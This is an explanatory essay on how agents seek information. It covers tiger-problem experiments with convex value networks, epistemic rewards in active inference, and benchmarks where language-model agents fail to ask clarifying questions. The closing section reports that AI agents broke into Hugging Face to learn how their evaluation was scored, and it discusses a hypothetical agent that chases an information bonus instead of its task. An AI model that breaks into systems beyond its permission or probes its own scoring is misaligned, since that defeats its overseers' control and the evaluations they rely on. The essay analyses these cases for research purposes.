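On the tiger problem, the remedies didn't help the networks learn. With perfect hearing, ordinary networks found the best policy in 193 of 200 training runs. Out of 200 runs each, networks with the penalty based on values found it in 183, those with the penalty based on slopes in 178, those with the curvature penalty in 69, and those with the hard restriction in 68.

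Among the successful networks, the convex ones typically did better than the ordinary ones when tested at levels of hearing accuracy they hadn't trained with (60, 80 or 90 per cent), though the best ordinary network did just as well. There was no noticeable difference between the two types when they had trained with imperfect hearing.

The gains were clearer on the rock task, where a robot's sensor becomes less accurate with distance. Over ten runs, the value and slope penalties both beat ordinary training, with the usual sensor and with several others. When the robots trained with a sensor that was perfect nearby and useless further away, only the slope penalty clearly beat ordinary training. Convexity seems to help mainly when a network has to evaluate beliefs far from those it was trained on.

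### Rewards for learning

Some designers reward an agent directly for what it learns. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, does this through a quantity called expected free energy, which the agent minimises. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of two terms. The "pragmatic" term measures how well the agent expects its observations to match its preferences, and the "epistemic" term measures how much it expects those observations to change its beliefs.

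Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, asks how close minimising expected free energy comes to optimal behaviour. The usual form of expected free energy evaluates a fixed sequence of actions, as if the agent couldn't respond to what it observes along the way. Planning this way gives observations no value, and the epistemic term partly compensates for that. Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, adding the term lowers an upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of the optimum.

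The result lowers the limit on the agent's possible shortfall, but this doesn't prove that the agent actually does better. The reduction can also be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 10, it is about 1 per cent of the part of the limit that comes from ignoring future signals. The proof assumes that the agent expects to gain at least 2.9 bits of information on every move, but the tiger's position never provides more than 1 bit. Wei calls this assumption conservative and notes that in many problems the value of information soon falls to zero, which makes the differences between the agents small.

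The proof also assumes that rewards are large enough compared with the epistemic term to keep the agent focused on its task. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem gets a bonus of 1.5 points for each bit it learns, and can also lift a cup to see how a freshly tossed coin has landed. Lifting the cup gives it 1 bit on every move, and so 1.5 points, but no other reward. Playing the tiger game well earns an average of about 1.08 points a move from the doors and listening, plus 0.33 from the bonus, so the agent will watch coins forever. With a bonus of 1 point per bit, it would play the tiger game instead.

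A newer form of expected free energy lets the planner account for how it will respond to future signals. Wei points out that the pragmatic term then already gives the optimal policy, so the epistemic term can only make the agent deviate from it. In the tiger problem, the planner would credit a growl twice, once for helping it choose a door and again for changing its belief. A designer can reduce the distortion by giving rewards more weight.

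Rewarding an agent for learning also differs from penalising it for uncertainty. Suppose we ignore the usual rewards for opening doors. An agent penalised for uncertainty would find the tiger and then leave the doors closed, since opening one moves the tiger and makes its location uncertain again. An agent rewarded for each bit of information it gained would open a door so that it had something to learn again.

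### Language models that don't ask

Agents built on large language models usually don't explicitly track a belief state or calculate the value of information, but we can still test whether they seek the facts that matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The requests left out facts that the models could get by asking. Some of these facts would change the best plan, while others were worded similarly but would not.

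When facts were missing, the models' first plans were unworkable on 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when the models had every fact from the start. But the models uncovered only 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32 to 41 per cent of those that wouldn't.

Asking about a fact can be reasonable even if the fact turns out not to matter. In the one-shot tiger problem, the agent is right to listen to two free growls, even though they may disagree and leave its choice unchanged. The models failed more clearly by missing about half of the facts that did matter. The small gap between the two rates also suggests that they weren't very good at telling which questions were worth asking.

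*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several other experiments with similar results. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models tended to ask for too little clarification, and this tendency grew as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, which removes or garbles details in requests to use software tools, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. In CLAMBER, models struggled to ask good questions even when they noticed that a request was ambiguous.

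*AgentAbstain* adds a control by pairing situations where an agent should ask with similar ones where it should act. An agent that always asked would do well on the first kind and badly on the second. The pairing therefore comes closer to testing whether an agent responds to the value of information than just measuring how often it asks questions.

These results count against assuming that a capable system will seek information just because the information would help it, though they don't contradict Good's theorem or the theorems on world models.

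### What one incident can show

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored.

A single case like this can refute the claim that trained agents never take extra steps to get information. It also fits the idea of information as an instrumental goal, because knowing how scoring works could help an agent get a high score. But it can't show how common such behaviour is, or whether agents with very different goals would do the same. Many agents with similar training and tasks are much closer to one example than to many independent ones.

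The agents' motives are also hard to establish. Training might have given them a habit of investigating how they are scored, even when the information couldn't help them. An agent's written reasoning may offer clues, but it might not reveal everything that caused its behaviour.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give agents a range of tasks in a sealed environment and, in some of them, make it clear that the score was already fixed. Agents that gathered information only for its instrumental value should then investigate the scoring less. Agents that investigated it just as much would be behaving more like the agent that is rewarded for watching coins.
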